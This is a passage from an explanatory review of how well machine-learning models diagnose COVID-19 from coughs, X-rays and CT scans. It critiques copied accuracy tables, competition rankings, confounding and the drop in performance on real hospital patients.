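Coppock and colleagues compared the audio network with a questionnaire model on a test set assembled to resemble the general population. In this set, 65% of infected people and 20% of uninfected people had symptoms, and the two groups had the same mix of ages and sexes. The questionnaire model was a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees. It used reported symptoms, existing lung conditions, age, gender, smoking and ethnicity. A third model used the same answers plus the audio network's output.

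| Model | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Audio alone | 0.733 | 0.717 to 0.748 |
| Questionnaire alone | 0.757 | 0.743 to 0.771 |
| Questionnaire and audio | 0.787 | 0.772 to 0.801 |

The questionnaire did slightly better than the audio network, even though the team ran the random forest on default settings. Audio alone was also no better than predicting COVID-19 for anyone with a symptom, a rule with an AUC of 0.73 under the same assumptions.

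The result was clearer on the Cambridge data. On the original test set of 200 people, the questionnaire had an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.68 for SSAST on coughs and 0.66 for the Cambridge team's own cough network. The intervals for the questionnaire (0.76 to 0.86) and SSAST (0.62 to 0.74) do not overlap.

A questionnaire depends on honest answers. Someone who wants to board a plane may deny having a cough, and a recording would be harder to fake. None of these experiments tested that situation, because the participants were volunteers with little reason to lie.

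### The case against matching on symptoms

COVID-19 causes coughs, sore throats and hoarseness, so a network that detects these is detecting real effects of the disease. Matching removes this part of the signal by making symptoms equally common in the infected and uninfected groups. The matched score of 0.619 therefore understates how well an audio test would separate infected from uninfected people in the general population.

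Coppock and colleagues would accept much of this objection, because they used the matched test to look for a sound that COVID-19 causes and that people cannot notice themselves. Asking people about symptoms they can notice is simpler than inferring those symptoms from a recording. The simulated general population addresses the objection directly, because symptoms there remain more common among infected people and the audio classifier can use them. Its AUC rises to 0.733, but the questionnaire still does better.

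A harder point for the team is that adding audio to the questionnaire raised the AUC by 0.03, far more than chance would explain. The full title of the paper, which ends "over simple symptoms checkers", is a little too strong if readers take it to cover this combination. Whether 0.03 would help anyone depends on the costs of mistakes, which the team expressed in infections prevented. In the simplest version, the expected benefit of one test is

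π × (R − ε) × sensitivity − (1 − π) × ε × (1 − specificity)

Here π is the prevalence, R is the number of people an infected person would infect without isolating, and ε is the harm of isolating one person, measured in infections. Suppose 1,000 people take a test, 20 of them are infected, R is 1 and ε is 0.02. The any-symptom rule, with a sensitivity of 65% and a specificity of 80%, flags 13 infected and 196 uninfected people. The benefit is 13 × 0.98 − 196 × 0.02, or about 8.8 infections prevented. If isolating a person does ten times as much harm (ε = 0.2), the benefit is about −29, so not testing would be better.

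Coppock and colleagues applied this formula to their models at many values of prevalence, R and ε, choosing the best threshold each time. The questionnaire alone did better for some values, and the questionnaire combined with audio did better for others. Adding audio therefore had no consistent practical advantage, even though it raised the AUC. The values of R and ε are illustrative. The simulated population also came from the same volunteers, so any unrecorded differences between the recruitment channels could still have helped the audio network.

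### Audio studies from 2025 and 2026

Lin, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *SympCoughNet*, used the UK recordings to train a network that receives a cough and 14 answers about symptoms. They cite the UK findings on confounding but split the data without matching.

| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Cough only | 75.2% |
| Symptoms only, small network | 81.75% |
| Cough and symptoms | 89.3% |

Lin and colleagues emphasise that their model leads the best of the other audio models by 13 percentage points. Its lead over symptoms alone is about 7.5 points. The any-symptom rule would be right for about 81% of the UK volunteers, almost as often as the small network trained on symptoms. Calling everyone uninfected would be right for about 65%.

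The remaining 7.5 points could come from useful information in the coughs, but the test set has the same recruitment bias as the training set. Each participant also made several recordings, and Lin and colleagues do not say whether one person's recordings could appear in both sets. They argue that matching during training shrinks the dataset and may push a network towards other confounders, so they instead checked their model on people who shared a symptom. The AUC fell from 0.95 overall to 0.72 among people with a fever and 0.64 among those who had lost their sense of taste. These figures still do not isolate the contribution of sound, because the network also received the answers about the other 13 symptoms.

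They also trained a network to infer symptoms from the recordings, with an average accuracy of about 85%. It was 96% accurate for diarrhoea but only 63% accurate for cough. Diarrhoea was rare among the participants, so a program that always answered "no" would also have been highly accurate.

Other recent work still relies on self-reported infections. *CoughViT* (2025) evaluates COVID-19 detection on 965 people, of whom 172 reported having COVID-19 or symptoms like it. If symptoms alone are enough for the label, a questionnaire can reproduce part of it by definition. *RespiraMFM* (2026) includes the PCR-tested UK recordings and reports how often each symptom occurs among people who tested positive and negative, so readers can see the imbalance. *SpeechDx* (2026), a benchmark for medical speech models, includes the Cambridge recordings, in which participants reported their own COVID-19 status.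 One curated subset of those recordings is balanced for COVID-19 status, but the two groups can still differ in how many people have a cough.

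## Published accuracy tables and competitions with a shared test set

A paper on a new COVID-19 classifier usually includes a table comparing the new model's accuracy with figures copied from earlier papers, and the new model usually comes first. The figures often come from different test sets, so the table may not rank the models correctly.

### A ranking with 100% at the top

In their 2025 literature review, Caliman Sturdza and colleagues rank 19 studies by their average accuracy, sensitivity and specificity. Loey and colleagues come first, with 100% accuracy on 306 X-rays. Wu and colleagues come last, with 76% on 495 CT images.

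*An Overview of Deep Learning Techniques on Chest X-Ray and CT Scan* lists an accuracy of 80.56% for what appears to be Loey and colleagues' study, with the same number of X-rays and the same network, GoogLeNet. Of the 306 images, 69 show COVID-19 and 79 each show normal chests, bacterial pneumonia and viral pneumonia. *A Review on Deep Learning Techniques for the Diagnosis of Novel Coronavirus* reports that the team used three versions of the dataset. The 80.56% is presumably the accuracy on all four classes, and the 100% the accuracy on an easier version, such as COVID-19 against normal chests.

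Both figures probably come from very few images. The smallest test set that can give 80.56% has 36 images, about 12% of the collection, with 29 classified correctly. If the team tested the same share of the 148 COVID-19 and normal X-rays, 100% would mean 17 correct out of 17, with a 95% confidence interval of 82% to 100%.

The ranking also puts a study with 97% accuracy and no other figures in eleventh place, below the sixth-place study, which averages 94%. The fifteenth-place study has an accuracy of 92% and a specificity of 7%. Both figures can be right only if about 94% of its test cases were infected, so the 7% is probably a misprint.

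Caliman Sturdza and colleagues warn in the caption of another table that its metrics are not directly comparable, but they give no such warning for the ranking. They also suspect that many early accuracies of 95% to 100% were wrong because test samples had been used in training.

### Beating last year's entrants on the validation data

Farag, Upadhyay and colleagues (2024), in *COVID-19 Detection from Pulmonary CT Scans Using a Novel EfficientNet*, describe a model they built for the 2024 round of COV19D, a series of competitions in detecting COVID-19 on CT scans. The model selects 40 slices from each scan, classifies each one and combines the results into a diagnosis. They claim that it outperforms every entry from the previous year on the competition's validation data.

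The competition uses the macro F1 score. The F1 score of a class is

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

The macro F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one computed with the infected class as positive and the other with the uninfected class as positive.

| Model | Macro F1 on validation data |
|---|---|
| Farag and colleagues | 93.67 |
| Turnbull | 93.2 |
| Hsu and colleagues | 92.2 |
| Rondinella and colleagues | 90.21 |
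| Morani | 85.1 |

The validation set had 326 scans, so the lead over Turnbull is about one and a half scans. Farag and colleagues copied the other four figures from the rivals' papers. The organisers changed the validation set from 374 scans in 2021 to 326 in 2024, so the rivals may have been scored on different scans. Farag and colleagues also tried three ways of combining the 40 answers on the same validation data and put one of the two best results in the table. The three results differ by about one scan, so this choice mattered little.

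The competition then tested the new entries on scans whose labels the teams did not have. *Domain adaptation, Explainability & Fairness in AI for Medical Image Analysis* (Kollias, Arsenos and Kollias, 2024) reports that Farag and colleagues' best score was 93.63, almost the same as on the validation data. This placed them fifth among the six teams that beat the organisers' baseline. Turnbull's team won with 94.89 and Hsu's came third with 94.39, both using newer models. Farag and colleagues had estimated their own model's performance well, but beating the previous year's figures gave little indication of where they would finish.

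### What differs between the rows

| Difference | What it can do to the figure |
|---|---|
| Images | First place in the 2025 ranking comes from X-rays, second place from CT scans |
| Classes | GoogLeNet apparently has 100% or 80.56% on the same collection, depending on the classes |
| Split | One network had 98.5% on the São Paulo slices with a slice-level split and 86.6% with a patient-level split |
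| Prevalence | With 100 infected cases among 5,071 X-rays, always answering "no" gives 98.0% |
| Tuning | Two papers give 69% and 80.79% for ResNet-50 on COVID-CT |

The prevalence example comes from a study by Minaee and colleagues, whose accuracy in the 2025 review is also 98.0%. Their network found every infected case, so it was much better than a program that always answers "no", but the accuracy does not show this. In Wu and colleagues' study, 368 of the 495 images show COVID-19, so always answering "yes" would be 74% accurate, close to their 76%.

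Differences in tuning are harder to see. In *Multi-scale alignment and Spatial ROI Module for COVID-19 Diagnosis*, Xu, Wang and Sowmya (2022) added two modules of their own design to standard networks. Their modified ResNet-50 reached 85.22% on COVID-CT, and they emphasise that this is 16.22 points above ResNet-50 "used alone". They took the 69% for the plain network from an earlier paper. Their table also includes a plain ResNet-50 from another paper that reached 80.79%, which is only 4.4 points below their result.

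They had also pre-trained their network on the São Paulo slices, which gave it another advantage. Without this step it reached 78.82%, lower than the better of the two plain networks. The COVID-CT comparison therefore gives no evidence that the modules helped. Xu and colleagues did make a like-for-like comparison on the São Paulo slices, where the modules raised the accuracy of two networks by about two points, but they split the data by slice rather than by patient.

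Copying also spreads errors. One row in their tables lists an accuracy of 100% and a positive predictive value of 92.86%, but a model with 100% accuracy would also have a positive predictive value of 100%. Another lists a sensitivity of 85% and an F1 score of 96.2%, but the highest possible F1 score at that sensitivity is 91.9%.

### The best of twenty equal models

Even if every row came from a sound test, chance would favour the top one. Suppose twenty teams each build a model that is right 90% of the time, and each team tests its model on its own 300 images. A typical model gets 270 right, but the scores vary with a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 300), or 1.7 points. The expected best score is approximately

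p + c × √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the true accuracy, n the number of test images and c a number that grows with the number of models. For twenty models c is about 1.87, so the best score is about 93%. The worst is about 87%. A table of the results would show a spread of six points among models that are equally good, and a new test of the winner would give 90% on average.

The effect is stronger with smaller tests. With 50 images each, the best of the twenty would score about 97%. (The formula gives 98%, but it is less exact for small tests.) Published models are not all equally good, so luck explains only part of the differences between them. But a review that picks the highest accuracy from dozens of small studies will tend to pick one that scored high partly by luck.

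### One public test set, used many times

Testing all the models on the same images removes some of this luck, because an easy test set is easy for every model. But some models will still get more of the borderline images right by chance, and a team that tries many variants on the test images and reports the best one will have selected partly for luck.

Xu and colleagues compared six schedules of pre-training and training on COVID-CT. Each of the six accuracies, from 78.82% to 85.22%, corresponds to a whole number of images out of 203, the size of the standard test set, so they apparently compared the schedules on the test images. They used the best of the six accuracies to compare their model with others. They had set aside 15% of the collection for validation but apparently did not use it to choose the schedule.

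A whole field can also select models on the test set, even if no single team does. If fifty teams each test one model on a public test set and only the highest scores attract attention, the leading model has been selected on the test set just as if one team had tried fifty variants. Later teams then copy the leading model's design, including any features that suit only the test images.

### Comparing two models on the same images

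When two models classify the same images, a paired comparison can show whether the difference in their scores is likely due to more than chance. For example, model A might get 280 of 300 images right and model B 272. These are the totals for COVID-Net and ResNet-50, but the breakdown below is invented.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 262 | 18 |
| A wrong | 10 | 10 |

The 262 images that both models got right and the 10 that both got wrong do not help to decide which is better. Only the other 28 do. If the models were equally good, each of these 28 would be as likely to favour A as B, like the toss of a coin. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from an even one. With b images that only A got right and c that only B got right, the statistic is

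χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (18 − 10)² / (18 + 10) = 64 / 28 ≈ 2.3

The p-value, the chance of a split at least this uneven between equally good models, is about 0.13, or 0.18 with an exact calculation. Both are above the usual 0.05 threshold, so the test does not establish that A is better. The 95% confidence interval for A's lead runs from −0.8 to 6.1 points, so A could be clearly better or B slightly better.

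The outcome depends on how often the models disagree. If A alone had been right on nine images and B alone on one, the totals would still be 280 and 272, but the statistic would be 64 / 10 = 6.4 and the p-value about 0.01. Telling the two cases apart requires each model's result on each image, which a copied accuracy does not include.

McNemar's test assumes independent cases, so it needs one image or one diagnosis per patient. It also compares two trained networks, not two designs, and retraining the same design from a different random start can change the result by several images.

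### The COV19-CT-DB competitions

In a competition, all teams face the same test data, and the organisers withhold its labels. The COV19D competition series uses COV19-CT-DB, a database of chest CT scans that Kollias, Arsenos and colleagues collected from many hospitals between September 2020 and March 2021 (*MIA-COV19D*, 2021). Teams receive labelled scans for training and validation, then submit one diagnosis for each test scan, so they cannot score points for separate slices.

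| Round | Test | Best macro F1 | Second | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Detection | 90.43 | 90.06 | 67 |
| 2022 | Detection | 89.11 (two teams) | 87.87 | |
| 2024 | Detection | 94.89 | 94.60 | 85.11 |
| 2024 | Detection at other hospitals | 77.55 | 77.21 | 60.16 |

The 2022 figures come from *Enhanced detection of the presence and severity of COVID-19 from CT scans* (2023), Turnbull's paper for the third round. The 2022 round also had a second task, for which Kollias, Arsenos and Kollias had some of the infected patients' scans graded into four levels of severity (*AI-MIA*, 2022). The best score on that task was 51.76.

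Validation scores can overstate performance on test data with hidden labels. In *Cov3d*, Turnbull (2022) reported a macro F1 of 94.76 for detection on the validation data, and the model scored 87.87 on the test data. For severity, the score fell from 75.52 to 46. *Evaluating Volumetric and Slice-Based Approaches for COVID-19 Detection in Chest CTs* reports a smaller drop for the 2021 runner-up, from 92.34 to 90.06.

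Luck still affects the order of the teams. Each team could submit up to five sets of predictions, and only the best counted. The five submissions from the 2021 winners, from Fudan University, scored between 84.8 and 90.43, and only the one that scored 90.43 beat the runner-up's 90.06. If only first submissions had counted, the winner would have been different in both 2021 and 2024. Coppock (2023) describes the same limit of five in two challenges on detecting COVID-19 from coughs and speech.

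The leads are also small. In 2024 the top four teams were within 0.65 points of one another, while the winner's five submissions ranged over 2.33 points. Kollias and colleagues do not give the size of the test set. If it had 1,000 scans, the gap between first and fourth would be about six scans, which would be significant under McNemar's test only if the two models' results differed on fewer than ten scans.

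### Why the winning scores rose

The best detection score rose from 90.43 in 2021 to 94.89 in 2024, which looks like progress. The F1 scores of the two classes allow a check, because for each class

correct answers / total errors = F1 / (2 × (1 − F1))

The 2021 winners had an F1 of 83.60 for infected patients and 97.27 for the others. These scores imply about 2.5 correct positives and 17.8 correct negatives for every error, an accuracy of 95.3%. They also imply that between 12% of the test scans (if every error was a false alarm) and 17% (if every error was a missed infection) were from infected patients. The same calculation for the 2024 winners gives an accuracy of 95.1% and an infected share of 37% to 42%.

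The accuracy hardly changed. The macro F1 was lower in 2021 largely because infected patients were rarer, so the same number of false alarms lowered the F1 score for the infected class by more. The scans also differed, so the lower score does not show that the models failed to improve, and a score from one round cannot serve as a baseline in another.

The second challenge of 2024 tested models on scans from other hospitals, for which teams had only 239 labelled and 494 unlabelled training scans. The best score, 77.55, is 17 points lower than in the detection challenge. Part of this fall also comes from prevalence, because by the calculation above only 4% to 10% of these test scans were of infected patients. A model that correctly classified 95% of infected patients and 95% of uninfected patients would have a macro F1 of about 95 if 40% of patients were infected, but about 85 if 7% were. Prevalence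 could therefore account for more than half of the fall, and the new hospitals for the rest.

### What the shared scans leave open

Two radiologists and two lung specialists labelled the scans in COV19-CT-DB by reading them, and agreed about 98% of the time. Because the labels come from the images, the test is circular, as in some of the 2020 studies. The scores measure how well a model agrees with these doctors, not how many infections it finds. Kollias and colleagues, however, present this labelling as an advantage over databases that rely only on RT-PCR.

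Any bias in the choice of scans also affects all the teams. The 2021 paper does not break down the infected and uninfected scans by hospital, so it is unclear how much a model could gain by recognising a scanner. It also mentions no rule for keeping all scans of one person in the same set. If the database has either flaw, it can raise every entry's score, and the ranking will favour the model that exploits it best.

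The teams do not all train on the same data. The rules on the University of Lincoln's *4th COV19D Competition* page allow teams to use any public dataset they declare. A winner may therefore have had a better design, more data or more computing time, and readers cannot tell from the score which of these led to the win.

In 2025, the organisers of the series published a paper on diagnosis across several sources. *Vision-Language Model Based Multi-Expert Fusion for CT Image Classification* (2026) cites it, and *Robust Multi-Source Covid-19 Detection in CT Images* (2026) addresses the same problem.

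### STOIC2021 and severe disease

The STOIC2021 challenge used French CT scans from a project with 10,735 subjects. Unlike COV19D, it mainly scored predictions of severe COVID-19, defined as intubation or death within one month. The labels for this task come from what happened to the patients, not from a reading of the scans.

The organisers released scans of 2,000 people with suspected COVID-19, together with their RT-PCR results, age, sex and outcome after a month, and teams used these to develop their models. In the final phase, teams submitted their training code instead of a finished model, and the organisers ran it on a larger, private set of scans. All the finalists therefore had the same additional training data, and none could tune a model by looking at those scans.

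The winning model had an AUC of 0.815 for separating severe from non-severe COVID-19. Predicting which patients will need a ventilator is harder than spotting pneumonia on a scan, so this result would look misleadingly poor in a table of copied results beside a detection model with an AUC of 0.99. The natural baseline is a model that uses only the patient's age and sex, since older patients are more likely to become severely ill.

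### What a fair claim to outperform requires

A team that wants to show that its model A is better than model B needs more than a higher number.

- **Equal training.** Both models get the same training images and the same pre-training, and the team spends as much effort tuning B as A.
- **An untouched test set.** The team chooses among variants on validation data and uses the test set once, with patients who do not occur in the training data.
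- **Comparable patients.** The infected and uninfected patients come from the same hospitals and months, in proportions close to those where doctors would use the model.
- **A paired result.** The team reports the cases that only A or only B got right, and a confidence interval for the difference, over several training runs.
- **A simple rival.** Both models also have to beat a cheap method, such as a symptom questionnaire or a rule based on age and sex.

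Few teams can collect new patients for every paper, but most of the items on the list need only computing time. Competition organisers can supply the paired result most easily, because they already have every team's answers for the same scans. For each pair of leading teams, they could publish the number of scans that only one of the two got right.

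## Performance on patients in working hospitals

A fair comparison on a prepared test set can rank two models, but a hospital also needs to know how a model performs on its own patients. In a prospective test, a model scores patients as they arrive, before anyone knows who is infected. Morton (2022) reports in *AI falls short diagnosing COVID-19 in real-world trial* that none of the 45 diagnostic models in a recent review had undergone a prospective test.

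### One tool in 12 Minnesota hospitals

Sun, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *A Prospective Observational Study to Investigate Performance of a Chest X-ray Artificial*, tested a DenseNet-121 neural network at M Health Fairview, a group of 12 hospitals in Minnesota. They trained it mostly on the group's own X-rays: 2,220 from patients with a positive RT-PCR test between March and June 2020, and 36,288 taken between October 2016 and early March 2020. They also used 9,592 public images. The COVID-19 cases among these came from the Valencia and Cohen collections, and the rest came from two American collections that predate the pandemic.

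The team knew about shortcuts and took precautions against them. One program outlined the lungs so that the classifier would rely mainly on that area. Two further checks removed about 10% of all images for being unusual, such as a side view labeled as a frontal one.

| Test | Images (infected) | Date of the uninfected patients' X-rays | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public collections | Not stated | Before the pandemic | Above 0.95 |
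| The same hospitals, July 2020 | 7,005 (1,777) | Same month | 0.80 |
| Indiana University | 10,002 (3,001) | 2019 | 0.76 |
| Emory University | 2,002 (1,001) | March to July 2020 | 0.72 |
| Live, one week in November 2020 | 683 (139) | Same week | 0.70 |
| Live, January to March 2021 | 5,335 (258) | Same months | 0.70 |

The network that scored above 0.95 on public images scored 0.70 on patients at the hospitals that had supplied most of its training data. Source confounding probably explains much of the public score, since the images of infected and uninfected patients came from different collections, which had also supplied training images. Outlining the lungs did not prevent this confounding. Sun and colleagues call the public result unrealistic.

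According to Morton, the journal version of the study gives lower external AUCs than the preprint, at 0.72 for Indiana and 0.66 for Emory. In both versions the score is lower at Emory, where the uninfected patients came from the same months as the infected ones. Indiana's uninfected patients had visited emergency departments in 2019. Two sites are too few to show that this difference in timing caused the difference in scores.

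A more likely explanation for the fall from 0.80 in July to 0.70 in live use is that the patients differed. The July test covered all adult X-rays, which could include those of people already in hospital with a known infection. The live tool ran only on patients whose RT-PCR result was negative or unknown, because a positive result confirms the diagnosis without an X-ray. Sun and colleagues think the tool might have done better on patients with a known infection.

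The labels may also have lowered the live score a little. Patients counted as infected if they had a positive RT-PCR test within four weeks of the X-ray, so someone who caught the virus two weeks after the X-ray would count as a missed case. If a fifth of the 258 patients labelled infected had caught the virus after their X-ray, and the tool ranked them no differently from uninfected people, its AUC for the others would be 0.75.

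The tool's AUC did not drift over four successive periods between January and March 2021. It was 0.69, 0.66, 0.70 and 0.74, with wide confidence intervals. The tool had more persistent trouble with mild disease. It gave each X-ray a score from 0 to 1, and about half of the infected patients scored 0.1 or lower. The median score was 0.2 for patients who later needed intensive care.

For the same months, the preprint reports a precision (positive predictive value) of 0.97 and a recall (sensitivity) of 0.45. These figures make more sense if they describe the uninfected class. It would be remarkable for 97% of alarms to be right when only 4.8% of patients were infected. The precision also rose from 0.95 to 0.98 as the prevalence fell from 7.1% to 3.5%, whereas a positive predictive value normally falls as a disease gets rarer. If the figures do describe the uninfected class, 97% of the people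 the tool cleared were uninfected, but it cleared only 45% of all uninfected people. That would mean its sensitivity was a little over 70% and only about 6% of its alarms were right.

The model's AUC was 0.72 for men and 0.66 for women. It was 0.65 for White patients and 0.94 for Asian patients, though only about 19 of the infected patients were Asian. Sun and colleagues suggest that the model performed better on minority patients because they were more severely ill, which makes the disease easier to see.

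The journal version adds a comparison with two radiologists, who classified 67.8% and 68.6% of X-rays correctly. The tool classified 63.5% correctly, a statistically significant difference. The radiologists' scores are also low, which suggests that X-rays carry limited information about COVID-19. Sun and colleagues think it is possible that no model can distinguish COVID-19 from other diagnoses using an X-ray alone. The tool's entry in a Radiological Society of North America catalogue, *Chest Radiograph AI Diagnostic Tool for COVID-19 (M Health Fairview)* (Sun, Peng and colleagues, 2022), recommends using the tool only alongside a doctor's judgement and a confirmatory test, with a threshold chosen for each institution.

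### Taking every patient in order

Another way to avoid a hand-picked test set is consecutive sampling, which means including every patient who meets the entry criteria, in the order they arrived. Ikenoue, Kataoka and colleagues (2021) did this in *Accuracy of deep learning-based computed tomography diagnostic system for COVID-19*, which tested Ali-M3, a program by the Chinese company Alibaba that estimates the probability of COVID-19 from a chest CT scan. They used the records of 617 patients with symptoms who had both a scan and an RT-PCR test at 11 Japanese hospitals between January and mid-April 2020. Japan's medical device regulator checked the data when it assessed the program for approval.

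| | Developers' test | Consecutive patients in Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 98.5% | 80.6% (233 of 289) |
| Specificity | 99.2% | 68.3% (224 of 328) |
| Accuracy | 99.0% | 74.1% (457 of 617) |

The AUC in Japan was 0.797. The developers had assembled 3,067 examinations of COVID-19, 1,996 of other pneumonia and 1,975 without pneumonia. Ikenoue and colleagues call this a two-gate design, because infected and uninfected people enter the study by separate routes, with their diagnoses already known. In a single-gate design, everyone enters for the same reason, here suspected COVID-19, and researchers then use swab results to separate infected from uninfected people.

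A single-gate study is a harder test because it includes doubtful cases. Some infected patients come on the first day of symptoms, when their lungs still look normal. Some uninfected patients have other diseases that cloud the lungs, and in the Japanese group 11% had chronic heart failure and 17% had cancer. Suppose a program correctly identifies 98% of uninfected people with clear lungs but only 50% of those with another lung disease. Its specificity is 98% if every control has clear lungs, but about 79% (0.6 × 98% + 0.4 × 50%) if 40% of the controls have another lung disease. The second figure is fairer because doctors would use the program on a mix of patients like this.

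Part of the fall arises because the developers counted some patients with a negative swab as infected when their scans looked like COVID-19. Ikenoue and colleagues estimate that the developers' specificity would have been about 81%, not 99.2%, if only positive swabs had counted. This change would hardly have affected sensitivity, so the 18-point fall in sensitivity must have another cause, possibly early or mild disease. Among patients whose date of onset was known, sensitivity rose from about 70% in the first days of symptoms to 100% by days 10 and 11. Among 86 people without symptoms, the AUC was only 0.623.

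Ikenoue and colleagues conclude that the program could help to rule out COVID-19 if doctors lowered its threshold from 0.5 to 0.2. This change raises sensitivity to 89.2% but lowers specificity to 43.2%. The program would then clear about 173 of the 617 patients, of whom 31 (18%) were infected. A doctor who relied on it would send those 31 to an ordinary ward. Far fewer of the cleared patients would be infected where the disease was rarer.

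Even this test was somewhat easier than one in an ordinary winter, because few patients had influenza that season. Ikenoue and colleagues could not check whether Ali-M3 can tell COVID-19 from other viral pneumonias.

### A different make of X-ray machine

Hospitals also differ in their equipment. Menéndez Fernández-Miranda, Marqués Fraguela and colleagues (2024), in *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*, measured the effect of this at two hospitals in northern Spain. They trained a VGG16 network on 300 X-rays from a Fujifilm machine at the first hospital, then tested it on four sets of 94 images. Half the images in each set were from infected patients and half from healthy ones, so the network could not use the machine to predict the diagnosis. Any loss of accuracy therefore came from the network's difficulty with unfamiliar images rather than from a shortcut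 that had stopped working.

| Test images | New to the network | Fall in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Fujifilm, second hospital | Hospital | 0.098 |
| Carestream, second hospital | Hospital, image processing | 0.189 |
| General Electric, second hospital | Hospital, image processing, detector response | 0.335 |

The network's accuracy fell to about chance on the General Electric images. The detector response, the rule that turns the radiation reaching the detector into a pixel value, is logarithmic in the Fujifilm and Carestream machines and linear in the General Electric one. Menéndez Fernández-Miranda and colleagues call this difference the main obstacle, but the General Electric machine also processes its images differently, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Each test had only 94 images.

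They then grouped the test images by the features the network had extracted. The images fell into three clusters, one for each make of machine, with images of infected and healthy people mixed within them. The same thing happened when the team cropped the images to the centre, which removed the metal markers. Fujifilm images from the two hospitals also mixed, so the make of machine affected the features more than the hospital did.

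The team also tried training on two makes of machine, replacing about a third of the Fujifilm training images with General Electric ones. The AUC on Fujifilm images from the first hospital fell by 0.080. However, that network was trained on only 202 Fujifilm images instead of 300, and the team did not test it on the General Electric images, where the change should have helped. They suggest training a separate network for each model of machine, but have not yet tried this.

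### Retraining on local images

A hospital could instead take a network from elsewhere and continue its training on local X-rays. A University of Chicago study shows that this may restore little of the lost performance, even within the same hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability of a deep*, started from a DenseNet-121 that separated infected from uninfected patients with an AUC of 0.76. Its training and test images came from 9,860 patients, each with an X-ray taken within two days of a first RT-PCR test. The AUC was 0.67 on 5,893 other patients from the same institution, selected in the same way but including some from 2021. An earlier analysis had examined age, sex, vaccination, severity, equipment and date, but none explained the fall.

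The team tried three remedies.

- Repeating the last phase of training on the second group of patients instead of the first gave an AUC of 0.61, lower than before. The network had 3,771 patients to learn from in this phase instead of 6,310.
- Fine-tuning, which means continuing to train the finished network, on half of the second group gave 0.70 on the other half. The gain of 0.03 was not statistically significant.
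- A penalty on large weights, a common way to reduce overfitting, gave 0.68.

To check whether the original AUC of 0.76 had been a lucky result, they then redrew the training and validation sets 200 times from the first group's training patients, trained a network on each, and tested all 200 on the same two test sets. On the first group's test set, the AUC averaged 0.71 and ranged from 0.66 to 0.73, so none of the networks reached 0.76. On the second group's, the average was 0.66, close to the original network's 0.67.

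Shenouda and colleagues conclude that a favourable division of the data may explain the original score, and they advise reporting results over many divisions. Part of the drop from 0.76 to 0.71 may instead come from their sampling method. They drew patients with replacement, so each training set contained on average only about 63% of the patients, some of them several times, and less variety in training usually lowers a score. The remaining gap of 0.05 between the two groups was still significant, so luck explains at most about half of the original fall of 0.09.

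### A hospital in Kuwait

Some external results look much better. Masoomi, Al-Kandari and colleagues (2026), in *Externally Validated Deep Learning Analysis of Chest Radiographs for Differentiating COVID-19*, trained a ResNet-50 entirely on public collections to sort X-rays into normal, COVID-19 and other viral pneumonia. It correctly classified 96.8% of 847 public validation images and 93.7% of 320 images from Adan Hospital in Kuwait and its clinics. Accuracy fell by only about three points, although networks trained entirely on public data did worst in earlier tests.

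The internal figure of 96.8% is doubtful. The published training curves level off at a validation accuracy of about 91%, and some validation images may have had copies in the training set. The team used both ChestX-ray14 and the RSNA competition set, whose images come from ChestX-ray14, and checked for duplicates only by comparing file names and similar records.

The Kuwaiti figure does not have this problem, but it comes from a selected group of patients. The team chose the 320 images from about 1,000, leaving out children, repeat examinations, poor images, mixed infections and patients with an uncertain diagnosis. A radiologist had already reported every "normal" patient's X-ray as clear. A doctor on duty cannot leave out the uncertain patients, for whom a second opinion would be most useful.

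The results for infected patients also suggest that those with visible disease were more likely to be included. The network recognised 84 of the 89 patients with a positive RT-PCR test (94.4%). If X-rays show signs in about 69% of infected people, as an earlier study in *Radiology* found, about 28 of the 89 should have had no visible signs, yet the network missed only five. It may have detected signs that radiologists miss, or used a shortcut. Masoomi and colleagues have not yet checked for shortcuts by covering the markers or the lungs. They describe the tool as an aid for sorting patients, not for diagnosis, and call for prospective tests at several hospitals.

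### Models that kept more of their score

Other models have done well on patients with suspected COVID-19. Kriza, Amenta and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence for imaging-based COVID-19 detection*, reviewed 12 studies that compared a model with human readers, and three of the results in the table come from their review. One is from Wehbe and colleagues' *DeepCOVID-XR* (2021), which combines several networks trained on 14,788 X-rays from a single American health system. The last two rows come from *An automated COVID-19 triage pipeline using artificial intelligence based on chest radiographs*, which describes a model tested in the United States and China, and from *COVID-19 Diagnosis on Chest Radiograph Using Artificial Intelligence*, a small comparison.

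| X-ray model | Test | AUC, model | AUC, radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCOVID-XR | 300 X-rays from a hospital not used in training | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Murphy and colleagues | 468 emergency patients, Netherlands | 0.81 | Not given |
| Chiu and colleagues | Patients screened in Hong Kong | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Triage pipeline | Two external test sets | 0.84 and 0.80 | Not given |
| Small comparison | Patients with and without COVID-19 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

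The triage pipeline had an AUC of 0.925 in internal testing, and its AUC was about 0.09 and 0.13 lower in external tests. The AUC of DeGrave and colleagues' networks fell by more than 0.2. A Dutch program for CT scans by Lessmann and colleagues had an AUC of 0.95 internally and 0.88 at another hospital.

In the studies with better results, the labels came from RT-PCR, and the infected and uninfected patients came from the same hospitals in the same months. DeepCOVID-XR was trained on images from consecutive adults at more than 20 sites between February and April 2020, regardless of test result. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on Henry Ford images that also met these conditions, and it did about as well at other sites as on held-out Henry Ford images.

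The amount of data seems to matter less. Castiglioni and colleagues trained on only 500 X-rays from two Italian hospitals and reached about 0.8. The Minnesota team had more than 38,000 local images, but its uninfected training patients predated the pandemic, and the patients seen in live use were harder to classify. The Chicago network had good labels and controls from the same period, and still scored only 0.67 on its second group. Good labels and matched controls make a model's score more believable but do not guarantee a high one.

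Measured performance also depends on the reference standard. DeepCOVID-XR had an AUC of 0.88 against RT-PCR and 0.95 against the radiologists' consensus, but the higher figure measures only agreement with the radiologists.

### What the tools added to a swab

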